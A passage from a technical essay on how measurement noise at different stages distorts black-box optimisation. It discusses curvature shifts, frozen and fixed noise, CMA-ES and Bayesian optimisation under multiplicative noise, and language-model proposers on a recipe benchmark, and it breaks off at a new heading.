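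This shift affects the optimiser's choice only if it changes how the designs rank, and for some common formulas it doesn't. If $g(z)=z^p$, the noise multiplies every expected score by the same number. If $g$ is a logarithm, the noise lowers every expected score by the same amount, about $\sigma^2/2$. Ada's pseudomobility is conductance divided by absorbance, which is a product of powers. Noise of 20 per cent on the absorbance raises every film's expected score by about 4 per cent, so the ranking stays the same. Noise on the conductance doesn't change the expected score.

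Noise on the raw light readings, by contrast, gives a small advantage to films that absorb little light, which in Ada's case are the lightly doped ones. In the simplest set-up, absorbance is the base-10 logarithm of the light sent into the film divided by the light that comes through. Multiplying the transmitted light by a random factor therefore adds an error to the absorbance, with the same typical size for every film. Noise of 10 per cent on the light reading gives an error of about 0.043 in absorbance, which is 4 per cent of an absorbance of 1 but 22 per cent of an absorbance of 0.2. Because the score is divided by the absorbance, this error raises the expected score by about 0.2 per cent for the first film and about 5 per cent for the second.

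### A score with a peak

The effect is larger when the score has a peak in $z$. Let

$$P=z-0.05z^2 .$$

Without noise, the best value is $z=10$, where $P=5$. Now let a factor with mean one and variance 0.25 (a typical error of 50 per cent) multiply $z$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]=1.25$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde P]=z-0.05\times1.25\,z^2=z-0.0625z^2,$$

which is exact here because the formula is quadratic. This curve peaks at $z=8$.

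| | $z=8$ | $z=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score without noise | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Mean score with noise on $z$ | 4.0 | 3.75 |

At $z=10$ the noisy score equals $5-5(\varepsilon-1)^2$, so readings that are too high or too low both lower it. The best value of $z$ moves away from 10 because a multiplicative error grows with $z$ and so lowers the expected score more at large $z$. An additive error with the same variance at every $z$ would lower all the expected scores by the same amount and leave the best value at 10.

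Engineers usually combine errors with the law of propagation of uncertainty, which JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out as the standard method. For independent inputs $z_i$ with typical errors $u(z_i)$, it gives

$$u^2(P)=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_i}\right)^2u^2(z_i).$$

The slope of $P$ at $z=10$ is zero, so the law predicts that noise in $z$ has no effect on the score there. JCGM requires higher-order terms when the formula is strongly nonlinear. In this example, with normal noise, those terms give a typical error of about 1.8 at the peak. The law describes only the spread of the score, so the drop of 1.25 in the mean score needs a separate calculation.

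More repeats don't cure the problem if the user averages the scores. A million evaluations of each design would trace the curve $z-0.0625z^2$ very precisely, and the optimiser would settle on 8 with great confidence. Averaging the readings of $z$ *before* applying the formula does help. With $M$ readings, the variance of the mean factor is $0.25/M$, and the expected score peaks at

$$z=\frac{10}{1+0.25/M},$$

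which is 8 for one reading, 9.4 for four and 9.8 for sixteen.

*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result. It covers estimates that average $M$ inner samples, apply a function $f$ to that average, and then average $N$ such results. If $f$ is nonlinear, $N$ and $M$ must in general both grow without limit for the error to vanish. For functions with a bounded slope, the mean squared error falls like $1/N+1/M$, and for smoother functions it falls like $1/N+1/M^2$. With $M$ fixed, the second term remains however large $N$ becomes. Linear functions are an exception because applying them before or after averaging gives the same result.

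Rainforth and colleagues also treat a case close to a list of designs, where the outer quantity can take only finitely many values. In that case, it is best to average all the samples for each value before applying the function, which restores the ordinary rate of $1/N$. For a film with 100 readings, this means applying the formula once, to the average of all 100. Someone who knows the noise variance could instead correct the formula. In the example, $\tilde z-0.04\tilde z^2$, where $\tilde z$ is the noisy reading, has exactly the right mean. But both remedies need the noisy readings, and a black-box optimiser receives only the score.

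### Does the value fluctuate, or only the reading?

Whether $z=8$ is a mistake depends on what the random factor represents. Suppose $z$ is the thickness setting for a coating, and the real thickness varies by 50 per cent around it. Customers then get an average of 4.0 from a setting of 8 and 3.75 from a setting of 10, so 8 is the right choice. If instead every coating is exactly as thick as intended and only the gauge fluctuates, customers would get 5.0 from a setting of 10, which is 0.2 more than from a setting of 8. The optimiser receives the same distribution of scores in both cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can tell the two cases apart.

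Theorists of evolutionary algorithms distinguish "prior" noise, which alters the solution before its evaluation, from "posterior" noise, which alters the score afterwards (*Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, 2018). A typical prior noise flips a random bit of the solution. The algorithm then receives the score of the disturbed solution but not the disturbed solution itself (*Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, 2020). Noise injected at the intermediate stage resembles prior noise in that it passes through a formula and can move the best expected score, but like posterior noise, it does not change the design or its true value.

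Chemists often face the real kind of fluctuation, because pumps and dispensers are imprecise. Aldeghi, Häse and colleagues (2021), in *Golem*, present an algorithm for this problem. The user tells Golem how much each setting is likely to vary. Golem then estimates, for every design tried, the expected result over that variation:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\delta)],$$

where $\delta$ is the random error in the settings. (This $g$ is a new objective, which takes the place of $f$ in the search.) To do so, it fits a decision tree, which divides the design space into boxes and predicts one value for each box. The expected result is then a sum of the box values, each weighted by the probability that the actual settings fall into that box. In a one-dimensional example where lower is better, the best setting moves from about 0.15 to about 0.7 as the noise grows, because the low point at 0.15 is deep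 but narrow.

Aldeghi and colleagues' main application is a protocol for high-performance liquid chromatography, a method that separates the components of a liquid. It has six settings, and the score is the area of a peak on the detector, which shows how much of the sample arrived. They fitted a model to 1,386 experiments and used it to examine the effect of noise in each setting. Noise in the tubing volume with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the allowed range lowers the expected area from over 2,000 to about 1,500, and noise of 20 per cent lowers it to slightly above 1,000. The best tubing volume stays at about 0.3 millilitres, so a large loss of score doesn't imply a large change in the best design. In contrast, the best sample loop volume rises from about 0.04 millilitres with 10 per cent noise to 0.06 with 20 per cent and 0.08 with 30 per cent.

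The same figures show how a wrong assumption about the noise worsens Golem's recommendation. If the sample loop really varies by 20 per cent and the user assumes 10, Golem recommends 0.04 millilitres where 0.06 would be best. If the user assumes 30, it recommends 0.08, which is needlessly cautious. Treating a pure misreading as a real fluctuation is the extreme case of overestimating the variation, since the actual variation is zero. Golem can't detect the error from the scores because, as Aldeghi and colleagues point out, noise in the settings and noise in the detector both show up as noisy measurements.

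Even a user who expects real fluctuations doesn't have to search with noisy inputs. Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026), in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of a cake recipe. Professionals develop it with accurate scales and consistent ovens, and other people then bake the cake with neither. The method looks for a design that stays good enough under the largest possible disturbance. With $t$ as the lowest acceptable score, it maximises the robustness radius

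$$\rho(x)=\sup\{r>0: f(x+\delta)\ge t \text{ whenever } \|\delta\|<r\},$$

so a recipe with a radius of 10 grams tolerates any error smaller than that. During the search, the method evaluates exactly the designs it asks for. Kinnunen and colleagues compared it with a method that perturbs the inputs during the search as well. The older method converged much more slowly and ended with a worse design, even when they told it the maximum disturbance in advance. In their setting, the fluctuation belongs in the objective, and adding it to the data only makes the search harder.

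Extra measurements can also show which kind of noise is present. A laboratory that suspects its gauge could measure one film ten times, then make ten films from the same recipe and measure each. Variation between readings of the same film comes from the instrument, and any further variation between films comes from real differences between them. In *Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input*, Nakashima and Kobayashi (2026) note that a manufacturer can't fully control a part but can often measure the finished one. They prove that an evolution strategy which uses these realised inputs estimates its direction of improvement with less variance than one that uses only the intended inputs, and in their experiments it converges faster.

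### How much of the noise reaches the score

"Twenty per cent noise" means different things at different stages. Suppose an intermediate value is the mean of sixteen equal measurements. If each measurement has its own independent noise of 20 per cent, the errors partly cancel, and the mean has noise of

$$\frac{20\%}{\sqrt{16}}=5\%.$$

If the random factor multiplies the mean itself, the noise in the mean stays at 20 per cent. An experimenter would have to apply 80 per cent noise to each measurement to produce the same noise in the mean. An optimiser that tolerates 20 per cent noise on the measurements but fails with 20 per cent on the mean may therefore have failed only because the mean was four times as noisy.

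The cancellation is weaker when the measurements are unequal. If one measurement is 85 and the other fifteen are 1 each, the large one dominates the mean, which has noise of 17 per cent. The cancellation also depends on the errors being independent. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If the standard is off, all ten calibrated values are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors would wrongly give 0.32 ohm. Similarly, if a weak lamp lowers all sixteen of a film's light readings by the same percentage, their mean is low by that percentage too.

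Other formulas enlarge the noise. For a product or a ratio, the squares of the percentage errors add, at least when the errors are small, so errors of 20 per cent in both the conductance and the absorbance give an error of about 28 per cent in the pseudomobility. Subtraction can increase the percentage error much more. If a signal of 100 and a background of 90 each have independent noise of 5 per cent, the difference of 10 has a typical error of 6.7, or 67 per cent.

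### Fresh, frozen and fixed factors

The stage determines which formulas the noise passes through. How long each factor lasts determines whether repeated measurement can remove it.

| Kind of perturbation | A new factor for each ... | What repeats achieve | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | evaluation | they average it out, except for the curvature shift | random mistakes |
| Frozen per design | design | nothing | favours designs with lucky factors |
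| Fixed per component | measurement or intermediate value, the same for all designs | nothing | can give the components wrong weights |
| Common | run, on the whole score | nothing | none |

Multiplying every final score by the same positive factor can't change the ranking, but multiplying an intermediate value can. If a miscalibrated gauge makes every $z$ in the peaked example read 25 per cent too high, the score peaks at a *reading* of 10, where the real value is 8. This constant error produces the same choice and the same loss of 0.2 as the fresh noise of 50 per cent did. Averaging the readings first can't reduce it, because they are all wrong by the same factor. A common factor can also change the ranking if it varies during the run. If each day has its own factor, films made on the same day keep their order, but Monday's films may look better than Tuesday's only because the factors differ.

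A frozen perturbation is a random error drawn once for each design, so evaluating the design again returns the same wrong score. *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues, 2022) analyses such errors on OneMax, a simple test problem where a design is a string of $n$ bits and its score, before the error is added, is the number of ones.

Random local search flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. A new string can pass this test through a lucky error instead of an extra 1-bit, so the accepted errors tend to grow. Soon the error inflates the current string's score so much that almost no neighbour can match it. For errors with a geometric distribution, the search almost always gets stuck after at most $\log^2 n$ accepted steps, so it makes almost no progress from its random start.

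The compact genetic algorithm does much better on the same kind of landscape. It stores the probability of a one for each bit rather than keeping any single string. In each round it draws two strings, compares their scores and moves the probabilities slightly towards the winner. Friedrich and colleagues prove that for normal errors of any fixed variance it reaches a string made up almost entirely of ones, although larger errors make the run longer. With high probability it never draws the same string twice on the way. *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (2024) remarks that it therefore doesn't matter whether the noise is frozen.

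The frozen errors average out in this case because the algorithm compares many strings, each with an independent error. But misspecification usually affects similar designs in similar ways. If the lithium salt makes one film's score too favourable, it will do the same for a film with nearly the same recipe, so comparing many such films won't remove the error.

### Fixed factors as wrong weights

Fixed factors on separate components are closer to misspecification, because they change what the score rewards. Suppose a user divides one unit of material between two layers, so that $x_1+x_2=1$, and wants to maximise

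$$V=0.5\ln x_1+0.5\ln x_2 .$$

The best division is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, where $V=-0.693$. The intermediate values are the two logarithms. Now multiply the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 for the whole run. The proxy becomes

$$P=0.75\ln x_1+0.25\ln x_2 .$$

When a weighted sum of logarithms has weights that sum to one, the best shares equal the weights. The optimiser therefore chooses $(0.75,\,0.25)$, and $V$ falls to $-0.837$. The two factors average one, but their effects don't cancel because each component keeps the same factor across evaluations. If every evaluation drew new factors with mean one, the expected score would equal $V$ and the best shares would stay at $(0.5,\,0.5)$.

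Moving the same fixed factors one stage earlier makes them harmless. If 1.5 and 0.5 multiply the measured amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the score is

$$0.5\ln(1.5x_1)+0.5\ln(0.5x_2)=V+0.5\ln 0.75 .$$

The error is now a constant, so it does not change how the divisions rank. Fixed factors on Ada's conductance and absorbance would not change the ranking either, because in a ratio they combine into one common factor. The weights become wrong when the score adds components that have already been multiplied by the factors.

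With a smooth, curved objective like this one, small errors in the weights lower $V$ very little. Factors of 1.05 and 0.95 lead to the division $(0.525,\,0.475)$ and lower $V$ by about 0.001. The weight error is a tenth as large as with factors of 1.5 and 0.5, but the loss is less than a hundredth as large.

A linear objective behaves quite differently. Let $V=0.51x_1+0.49x_2$, again with $x_1+x_2=1$. The best choice is to put everything into the first layer. Factors of 0.95 and 1.05 change the weights to about 0.485 and 0.515, and the optimiser now puts everything into the second layer. The loss is only 0.02, because the two designs were almost equally good, but with other weights the same factors could cause a loss of almost 0.05. More importantly, the switch may matter a great deal if the user also cares about something that neither $V$ nor the score includes, because the two designs have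 nothing in common. The harm from a fixed perturbation therefore depends on the shape of the objective as well as the size of the factors.

### Sensor noise and actuation noise in a robot

Experiments that move noise from one place to another in the same system are uncommon. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues ran one in robot learning (*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, 2025). A simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and it perceived its surroundings through 64 LiDAR readings (distances measured with laser light). In one condition, every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5, 5 or 7.5 per cent. In the other, a random action replaced the robot's chosen action with a probability of 2.5, 5 or 7.5 per cent. The noise was present in both training and testing, and each condition had five runs.

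Zhang and colleagues found actuation noise "more damaging than sensor noise at matched levels", though at 7.5 per cent even their method barely improved under either kind. The greater damage from actuation noise fits the distinction between real fluctuation and misreading, since a random action moves the robot, while a bad reading changes only what it perceives, although it may then act on that reading. But the levels match only as numbers. A standard deviation of 5 per cent on a distance and a 5 per cent chance of a random action have no common unit, so a different scale for either could reverse which kind appears more damaging. The sensor errors were also additive, and the robot was learning how to act over many steps, a different task from choosing one design by its score.

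The experiment also contains a clear case of noise that becomes systematic on its way through a formula. One of the rival methods gave the robot a reward whenever its 64 readings came within a distance of 0.1 of the readings at the goal. At the mildest setting, each reading had a typical error of only 0.025, and the errors averaged zero. A distance, however, adds up squared errors, which can't cancel. Over 64 readings, they put a robot standing exactly at the goal at a distance of about

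$$0.025\times\sqrt{64}=0.2,$$

twice the limit. The share of cases that earned a reward fell from about 0.64 to about 0.03, and the method lost most of the signal it was supposed to learn from.

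## How do different optimisers cope with a noisy score?

When fresh noise acts on the final score, averaging recovers the noise-free score, without the curvature shift that noise at an earlier stage can cause. An optimiser with a fixed budget can average in two ways. It can measure each design several times before comparing designs, which *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* calls explicit averaging. It can also measure many designs once each and combine them so that their errors partly cancel, which is implicit averaging. With 1,024 measurements per round, the extremes are measuring four designs 256 times each and measuring 1,024 designs once each.

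### New designs or repeated readings?

Random search has nothing to combine, so it can only average explicitly. Suppose the noise-free scores of random designs are standard normal, each reading has normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$, and the user can afford 100 readings. If the search gives each of $N$ designs $r$ readings and keeps the design with the highest average, the noise-free score of that design averages

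$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max \text{ of } N \text{ standard normals}]}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2/r}}.$$

More designs raise the numerator, and more readings of each design lower the denominator.

| Designs × readings of each | Noise equal to the spread of scores ($\tau=1$) | Noise three times the spread ($\tau=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 50 × 2 | 1.84 | 0.96 |
| 20 × 5 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
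| 5 × 20 | 1.13 | 0.97 |

Repeating measurements makes little difference when noise is moderate, but under strong noise, a search that measures each design only once loses almost a third of the value it could have achieved. Its winning measurement is also far too high, averaging about 7.9 for a design whose true value is 0.79.

### How a population averages

An evolution strategy such as CMA-ES can do better when each candidate is measured only once, because it moves to a weighted average of the better candidates rather than to the best one. The weights depend only on rank, so an extremely good reading does no more damage than one just good enough to rank first.

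The benefit of averaging comes mostly from directions unrelated to the score. Suppose a problem has ten settings, the score depends only on the distance to the optimum, and the centre is 10 units away. The strategy scatters twenty candidates around the centre, with a typical deviation of 1 in each setting. The best candidate lies about 1.9 units further along the line to the optimum, but its other deviations are random and put it about 3 units off that line, so moving there brings the centre about 1.3 units closer. The average of the best ten candidates advances only 0.8 units along the line, but the sideways deviations mostly cancel, so moving there brings the centre about 0.7 units closer.

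Jumping to the single best candidate is the better move without noise, but averaging ten candidates is better when the noise is three times as large as the real differences between the candidates' scores. At that noise level, the advance along the line shrinks to about 0.6 units for the single best and 0.24 for the average, while the sideways deviations stay as large as before. The net gain is about 0.12 for the single best and 0.20 for the average.

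In *BUP-TR*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers and found that this kind of averaging helped. They took 17 test functions with 10, 20 or 30 variables, added normal noise of constant size to every reading, and ran each combination five times. A run succeeded if it closed 99.9 per cent of the gap between the noise-free function's starting value and its minimum. NEWUOA fits a quadratic surface exactly through recent readings and moves to the lowest point of that surface within a limited region. Their variant, BUP-NEWUOA, also carries over information from earlier surfaces.

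| Standard deviation of the noise | CMA-ES | BUP-NEWUOA | NEWUOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7% | 88.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.0001 | 85.1% | 73.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.001 | 83.9% | 74.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.01 | 82.7% | 68.2% | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 62.4% | 39.6% | 3.5% |

CMA-ES was slightly behind without noise but clearly ahead with any noise. Hu and colleagues attribute this advantage to its rank-based selection over a population and its smoothed step-size adjustment, whereas an interpolating method fits its surface exactly to each bad reading.

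Interpolating methods shrink the spacing between readings as they close in on a minimum, so they amplify the noise most when precision matters. With three readings at a spacing of $h$, the estimated curvature has an error of $\sqrt6\,\sigma/h^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the function $x^2$, whose curvature is 2, noise of $\sigma=0.01$ gives a harmless error of 0.02 at a spacing of 1, but an error of 2.4 at a spacing of 0.1.

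Nelder–Mead, a classical method that moves a simplex (a triangle, in two dimensions) by replacing its worst corner, succeeded in only 19.2 per cent of runs at a noise level of 0.01. Noise isn't the only reason, since the method succeeded in only 38.4 per cent of runs on a wider noise-free version of the benchmark.

The noise levels are in each function's own units. A standard deviation of 0.1 is trivial for a function whose values start in the thousands and severe for one that starts at 1, so the 62.4 per cent is an average over problems with very different relative noise. The noise was also additive, so the table doesn't show what happens when the noise grows with the score.

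### Why multiplicative noise is different

CMA-ES gives each candidate a weight $w(q)$, where $q$ is the share of candidates with better scores and $w$ falls as $q$ rises. Uchida, Nishihara and Shirakawa (2024), in *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise*, point out that under noise this share can mean two things. If $f(x,z)$ is the score to be minimised and $z$ is the noise, they are

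$$q_{\text{reading}}=\Pr_{x',z'}\big[f(x',z')<f(x,z)\big]$$

and

$$q_{\text{mean}}=\Pr_{x'}\big[\mathbb{E}_{z}f(x',z)<\mathbb{E}_{z}f(x,z)\big].$$

An algorithm that ranks single readings works with $q_{\text{reading}}$, even if it responds to noise by enlarging its population or taking smaller steps. An algorithm that averages many readings of each candidate before ranking the candidates approximates $q_{\text{mean}}$.

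Uchida and colleagues prove that with $q_{\text{mean}}$ the true optimum always receives the greatest weight, whatever the noise. With $q_{\text{reading}}$ it does so under additive normal noise of constant size. Under multiplicative noise there is no such guarantee: for every search distribution, they can construct a function of the form $z\,f_0(x)+b$ and a noise distribution for which some other design has a greater expected weight than the optimum. (This holds for weights that form a strictly convex or strictly concave curve.)

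For example, suppose the noise multiplies each true score by a normally distributed factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the strongest normal noise in the experiments. Almost every candidate has a true score of 1, and one has the perfect score of 0. The factor is negative 31 per cent of the time, so 31 per cent of the ordinary candidates have measured scores below zero, while the perfect candidate's is always exactly zero. An algorithm that keeps the quarter of candidates with the lowest measured scores therefore never keeps the perfect one. It keeps a candidate with a true score of 2, twice as bad as the rest, 28 per cent of the time, because that candidate's measured score varies more.

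Enlarging the population doesn't help, since the percentages are the same among a million candidates, but repeating each measurement does. Averaging sixteen readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise factor to 0.5. The factor is then negative only 2 per cent of the time, so the perfect candidate beats 98 per cent of the others.

The example depends on factors that can be negative. If the factor is always positive, as with lognormal noise, a better design gets a better reading for any given factor, so a worse design cannot have a greater expected weight. Normal noise of 10 per cent practically never produces negative factors. The theorem is therefore relevant to very strong noise, and the problem will not arise in a noise test with positive factors of modest spread.

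RA-CMA-ES adjusts the number of readings per candidate as it runs. It splits each candidate's readings into two halves, ranks the candidates separately on each half, and computes how each ranking would move the search distribution. If the two moves agree closely, noise has little influence, and the algorithm lowers the number of readings. If they disagree, it raises the number by at most about 10 per cent per generation. The required correlation between the moves starts near 0.96 and falls as the number of readings grows, to about 0.7 at two readings per candidate and 0.5 at ten. The threshold falls because, beyond some point, taking an inaccurate step is a better use of the budget than taking another reading.

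On eight test functions with ten variables, only the two methods that repeat readings, RA-CMA-ES and the older UH-CMA-ES, still made progress under the strongest multiplicative noise. RA-CMA-ES overtook UH-CMA-ES late in the run on several functions, but did much worse on the Ackley function, which is mostly flat with small ripples and one sharp dip. Under additive noise, RA-CMA-ES roughly matched the methods that adapt the population size or the step.

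### What an added constant does

All eight of those functions have a minimum of zero, so multiplicative noise shrinks as the search approaches the optimum. If two designs have true scores of 1 and 2, where lower is better, and the noise is 10 per cent, the difference between them is more than four times its typical error. The same is true for scores of 0.01 and 0.02. Adding 100 to every score before the noise acts changes neither the order of the designs nor the true regret of choosing the wrong one. But the readings for the first pair are then about 101 and 102, each with an error of about 10, and the better design gets the lower reading only 53 per cent of the time.

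The constant is often just a convention about where zero lies. For example, 5 per cent noise on a temperature of 20 °C is one degree, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 5 per cent of that is almost 15 degrees.

Martin and Collins (2026), in *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, added 100, 10 and 0.67 respectively to three standard functions so that the noise would still matter near the minimum.

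The effect of multiplicative noise also depends on whether the user maximises or minimises the score. The experiments in *Confidence-based Ranking* use five noise profiles on functions scaled so that the optimum is 0 and a good first guess is about 1. Under the fitness-proportional profile, the noise grows with the score $F$ and vanishes at the optimum. Under the "inverse-proportional" profile, it grows with $|1-F|$ and is at full strength at the optimum. A user who maximises a positive score $P=1-F$ under multiplicative noise faces the inverse-proportional profile, although the fitness-proportional one is usually called multiplicative noise. Ada's pseudomobility is such a score, and its best films have the largest errors.

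### Where to spend the repeats

Measuring every candidate the same number of times wastes readings on poor candidates. The method in *Confidence-based Ranking* starts with three readings of each candidate and compares all pairs with a statistical test that allows for unequal noise. It then takes more readings only of the leading candidates and those it can't yet distinguish from them. Candidates with noisier readings may get more repeats. If too many ties remain at the end of a generation, the method raises the budget for the next one.

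The tests covered ten functions, five noise profiles and two noise levels, with 31 runs of each combination. The most informative comparison is with OPL-CMA-ES, which enlarges its population in response to noise. At the higher level of constant noise, OPL-CMA-ES beat the new method on seven functions and lost on three. Under fitness-proportional noise of the same nominal level, it tied on one and lost on nine. The paper illustrates one reason with a one-variable Ackley function whose noise rises and falls in waves. The function creates the same unequal-spread problem as the earlier two-group example. The population of OPL-CMA-ES drifted into a region of high noise, where lucky readings are the most extreme, while a genetic algorithm with the new ranking found the minimum.

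These rankings can change when the program clips variables to a permitted range. Under inverse-proportional noise at the higher level, OPL-CMA-ES won on one function and lost on seven without clipping, but won on six and lost on four with it. Clipping also lifted RA-CMA-ES from second-worst overall to third-best. On one function, clipping helped simply because many of the optima lie exactly on the boundary.

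Martin and Collins decide how long to measure *before* taking any reading. Their application is an exoskeleton that assists walking, tuned to minimise the wearer's energy use. A half-minute measurement of energy use has a typical error of 34 per cent, and a measurement of five and a half minutes an error of 0.4 per cent. (Their simulations added a further 3 per cent to both.) Their algorithm, AS-CMA, allows candidate $i$ a percentage error of

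$$\epsilon_i=\frac{k\,d_i}{\sqrt2\,\beta\,\bar y},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest other candidate, $k$ is a running estimate of how fast the score changes with distance, and $\bar y$ is the average score. With the recommended $\beta=1.3$, the algorithm should put two neighbours in the right order about 90 per cent of the time. The average score in the denominator is where an added constant makes itself felt: a larger $\bar y$ means a smaller permitted error and a longer measurement.

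In simulation, AS-CMA came within 5 per cent of the minimum and stayed there in 393 of 400 runs. It was 24 to 65 per cent faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed measuring time for each problem, though on one of the four problems the difference could have been due to chance. In a trial with one person, using it cut the energy needed for walking by 42 per cent, close to the 39 per cent expected from earlier work. The method requires an advance estimate of how error depends on measuring time, which Martin and Collins could make from 88 earlier trials. Without such a record, a black-box optimiser would have to estimate this relationship from repeated measurements.

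### Bayesian optimisation and the wrong noise model

The surrogate in Bayesian optimisation averages across designs. Its estimate for one design combines the reading there with what nearby readings suggest, and the weight of the reading depends on how noisy the model takes it to be. If the neighbours suggest a value with uncertainty $s$ and the model assumes noise $\tau$, the reading gets a weight of

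$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

Standard software assumes that the noise level $\tau$ is the same everywhere. Suppose the real noise is 20 per cent of the score, so that a design worth 10 has an error of 2 and a design worth 100 has an error of 20. A single fitted $\tau$ might be about 14. If the prediction for the poor design from its neighbours is 10, with an uncertainty of 5, and the reading is 14, the right estimate is about 13.4. The model estimates 10.4 because it gives too little weight to a fairly precise reading. If the prediction for the good design is 100, with an uncertainty of 20, and the reading is 140, the right estimate is 120, but the model estimates about 127. The surrogate therefore gives too much weight to lucky readings where the scores are best, and the optimiser will run more trials there.

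When noise multiplies the score by a random factor, taking logarithms turns that factor into an added error with the same spread for every design, as the surrogate model assumes. However, the step from 1 to 2 is larger on a log scale than the step from 60 to 100, so the surrogate has to describe the poor designs in more detail than necessary. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so this method doesn't work for scores that can be zero or negative.

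Martin and Collins ran Bayesian optimisation with a constant-noise model on data with multiplicative noise. On the two simplest of their four problems, it needed 71 and 50 per cent less time than AS-CMA. On the other two, where the variables interact or there are many local minima, it took about six times as long, and on one of them only 42 per cent of runs came within 5 per cent of the minimum. The noise assumption was wrong in the same way on all four problems, so it may not explain the difference on its own. Martin and Collins think the surrogate fitted the shape of the harder functions poorly, but concede that the lack of a multiplicative-noise model may also have put the method at a disadvantage. A run on log-transformed scores would have helped to separate the two explanations.

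The shape of the function also matters most in a study with purely additive noise. In *Multi-Variable Batch Bayesian Optimization in Materials Research*, Mia, Tiihonen and colleagues (2025) simulated searches over six variables. Each search tested 24 starting designs and then 50 batches of four, and they repeated it from 99 different starts. One test function was an upside-down Ackley function, which resembles searching for a rare material because a random design has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of landing on the upper part of the peak. The other was the Hartmann function, which has a broad peak and a second peak almost as high, and is more like tuning a manufacturing process.

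With noise of 2 per cent of the maximum, the search worked on both the Ackley and Hartmann functions. At 5 per cent, only a little more than half the Ackley runs found the peak, and at 10 per cent the typical surrogate was almost flat and no longer showed the peak. On the Hartmann function the search still worked at 15 per cent, but it lost the ability to tell the two peaks apart. The share of runs that ended nearer to the higher peak fell from 75 per cent without noise to 30 per cent at the highest noise levels. This is a mild failure for a user, since the second peak is only 4 per cent lower.

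Mia and colleagues report two further results that show how summary numbers can mislead. At 10 per cent noise, the surrogate's average error at the designs it had tried was smaller for Ackley than for Hartmann, because it had missed Ackley's peak and only had to fit the flat plain. They also tried defining noise as a percentage of the typical variation in the fitted surrogate instead of the maximum. Ten per cent under this definition is only about 2 per cent of the full range, and every Ackley run succeeded, compared with about a quarter under the first definition.

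*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona et al., 2026) compared Bayesian optimisation with Nelder–Mead on a simulated particle accelerator. The optimisers adjusted the strength and timing of the electric fields in four sections, eight settings in all, and the score was the percentage of particles that reached the end. Each reading had additive normal noise of 2 percentage points. Over ten runs of 75 trials each, Nelder–Mead's score seemed to rise fastest in the plot of noisy readings.

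Leon and colleagues call this impression misleading, partly because Nelder–Mead made much larger jumps between settings than their two step-limited versions of Bayesian optimisation, and large jumps can destabilise a real machine. To judge the solutions themselves, they set up a separate reference from runs with the measurement noise switched off. Nelder–Mead also doesn't normally re-measure the best corner of its simplex, so one lucky reading can keep a corner ranked best and pull the others towards it for many steps. A Bayesian surrogate would revise its estimate of the same setting as soon as neighbouring readings came in lower.

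### Language models as proposers

A language model that proposes designs directly has no built-in averaging, and nothing in the set-up obliges it to treat a score as uncertain.

Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, tested such proposers on FormulateBench, a set of 24 tasks. Each task is to choose plant-based ingredients and their amounts so that the mixture matches the nutritional profile of an animal product. There are 106 ingredients to choose from for meat and 90 for dairy. The proposer receives one score per recipe, its distance from the target. In the noisy version, it had ten batches of three recipes, and every score included additive normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the task's normalised scale. The experimenters judged the recommended recipe by its true distance.

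The study compared a language model that proposed everything, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser that did the same, and a combined method in which the language model chose the ingredients and a Bayesian optimiser set the amounts. The strongest language models on their own matched the combined method without noise but did worse than it with noise, even when told the noise level. The combined method did better than direct proposals for all three language models tested, significantly so for two.

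Knowing the noise level does not help on its own, because the budget is too small to average out the noise by repeating measurements. Suppose a change to the recipe improves the true score by 0.05. The difference between two single readings has an error of about 0.21, so the better recipe scores higher only 59 per cent of the time. Each recipe would need about 72 readings for the improvement to be twice its error, and the whole budget is 30. A proposer has to pool information across different recipes instead, which requires a statistical model as well as the noise level.

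When Thomas and colleagues gave three language-model agents the ability to run code, none ran a Bayesian optimisation loop, even when told that the software was installed. In most runs, the agents fitted no model to their data. This result describes the agents' habits rather than their ability, and they might well behave differently under other instructions. The combined method also has an advantage unrelated to noise. Its Bayesian optimiser takes over setting the amounts, which accounted for most of the error in each language model's first recipe.

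The noise in FormulateBench was additive, as it was in the studies by Hu, Mia and Leon and their colleagues, so these experiments give no direct evidence on how a language-model proposer behaves when the error grows with the score. They all also judged success by a hidden, noise-free version of the score being optimised, so they measure recovery from noise but don't cover systematic error in the score.

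### Which design to recommend

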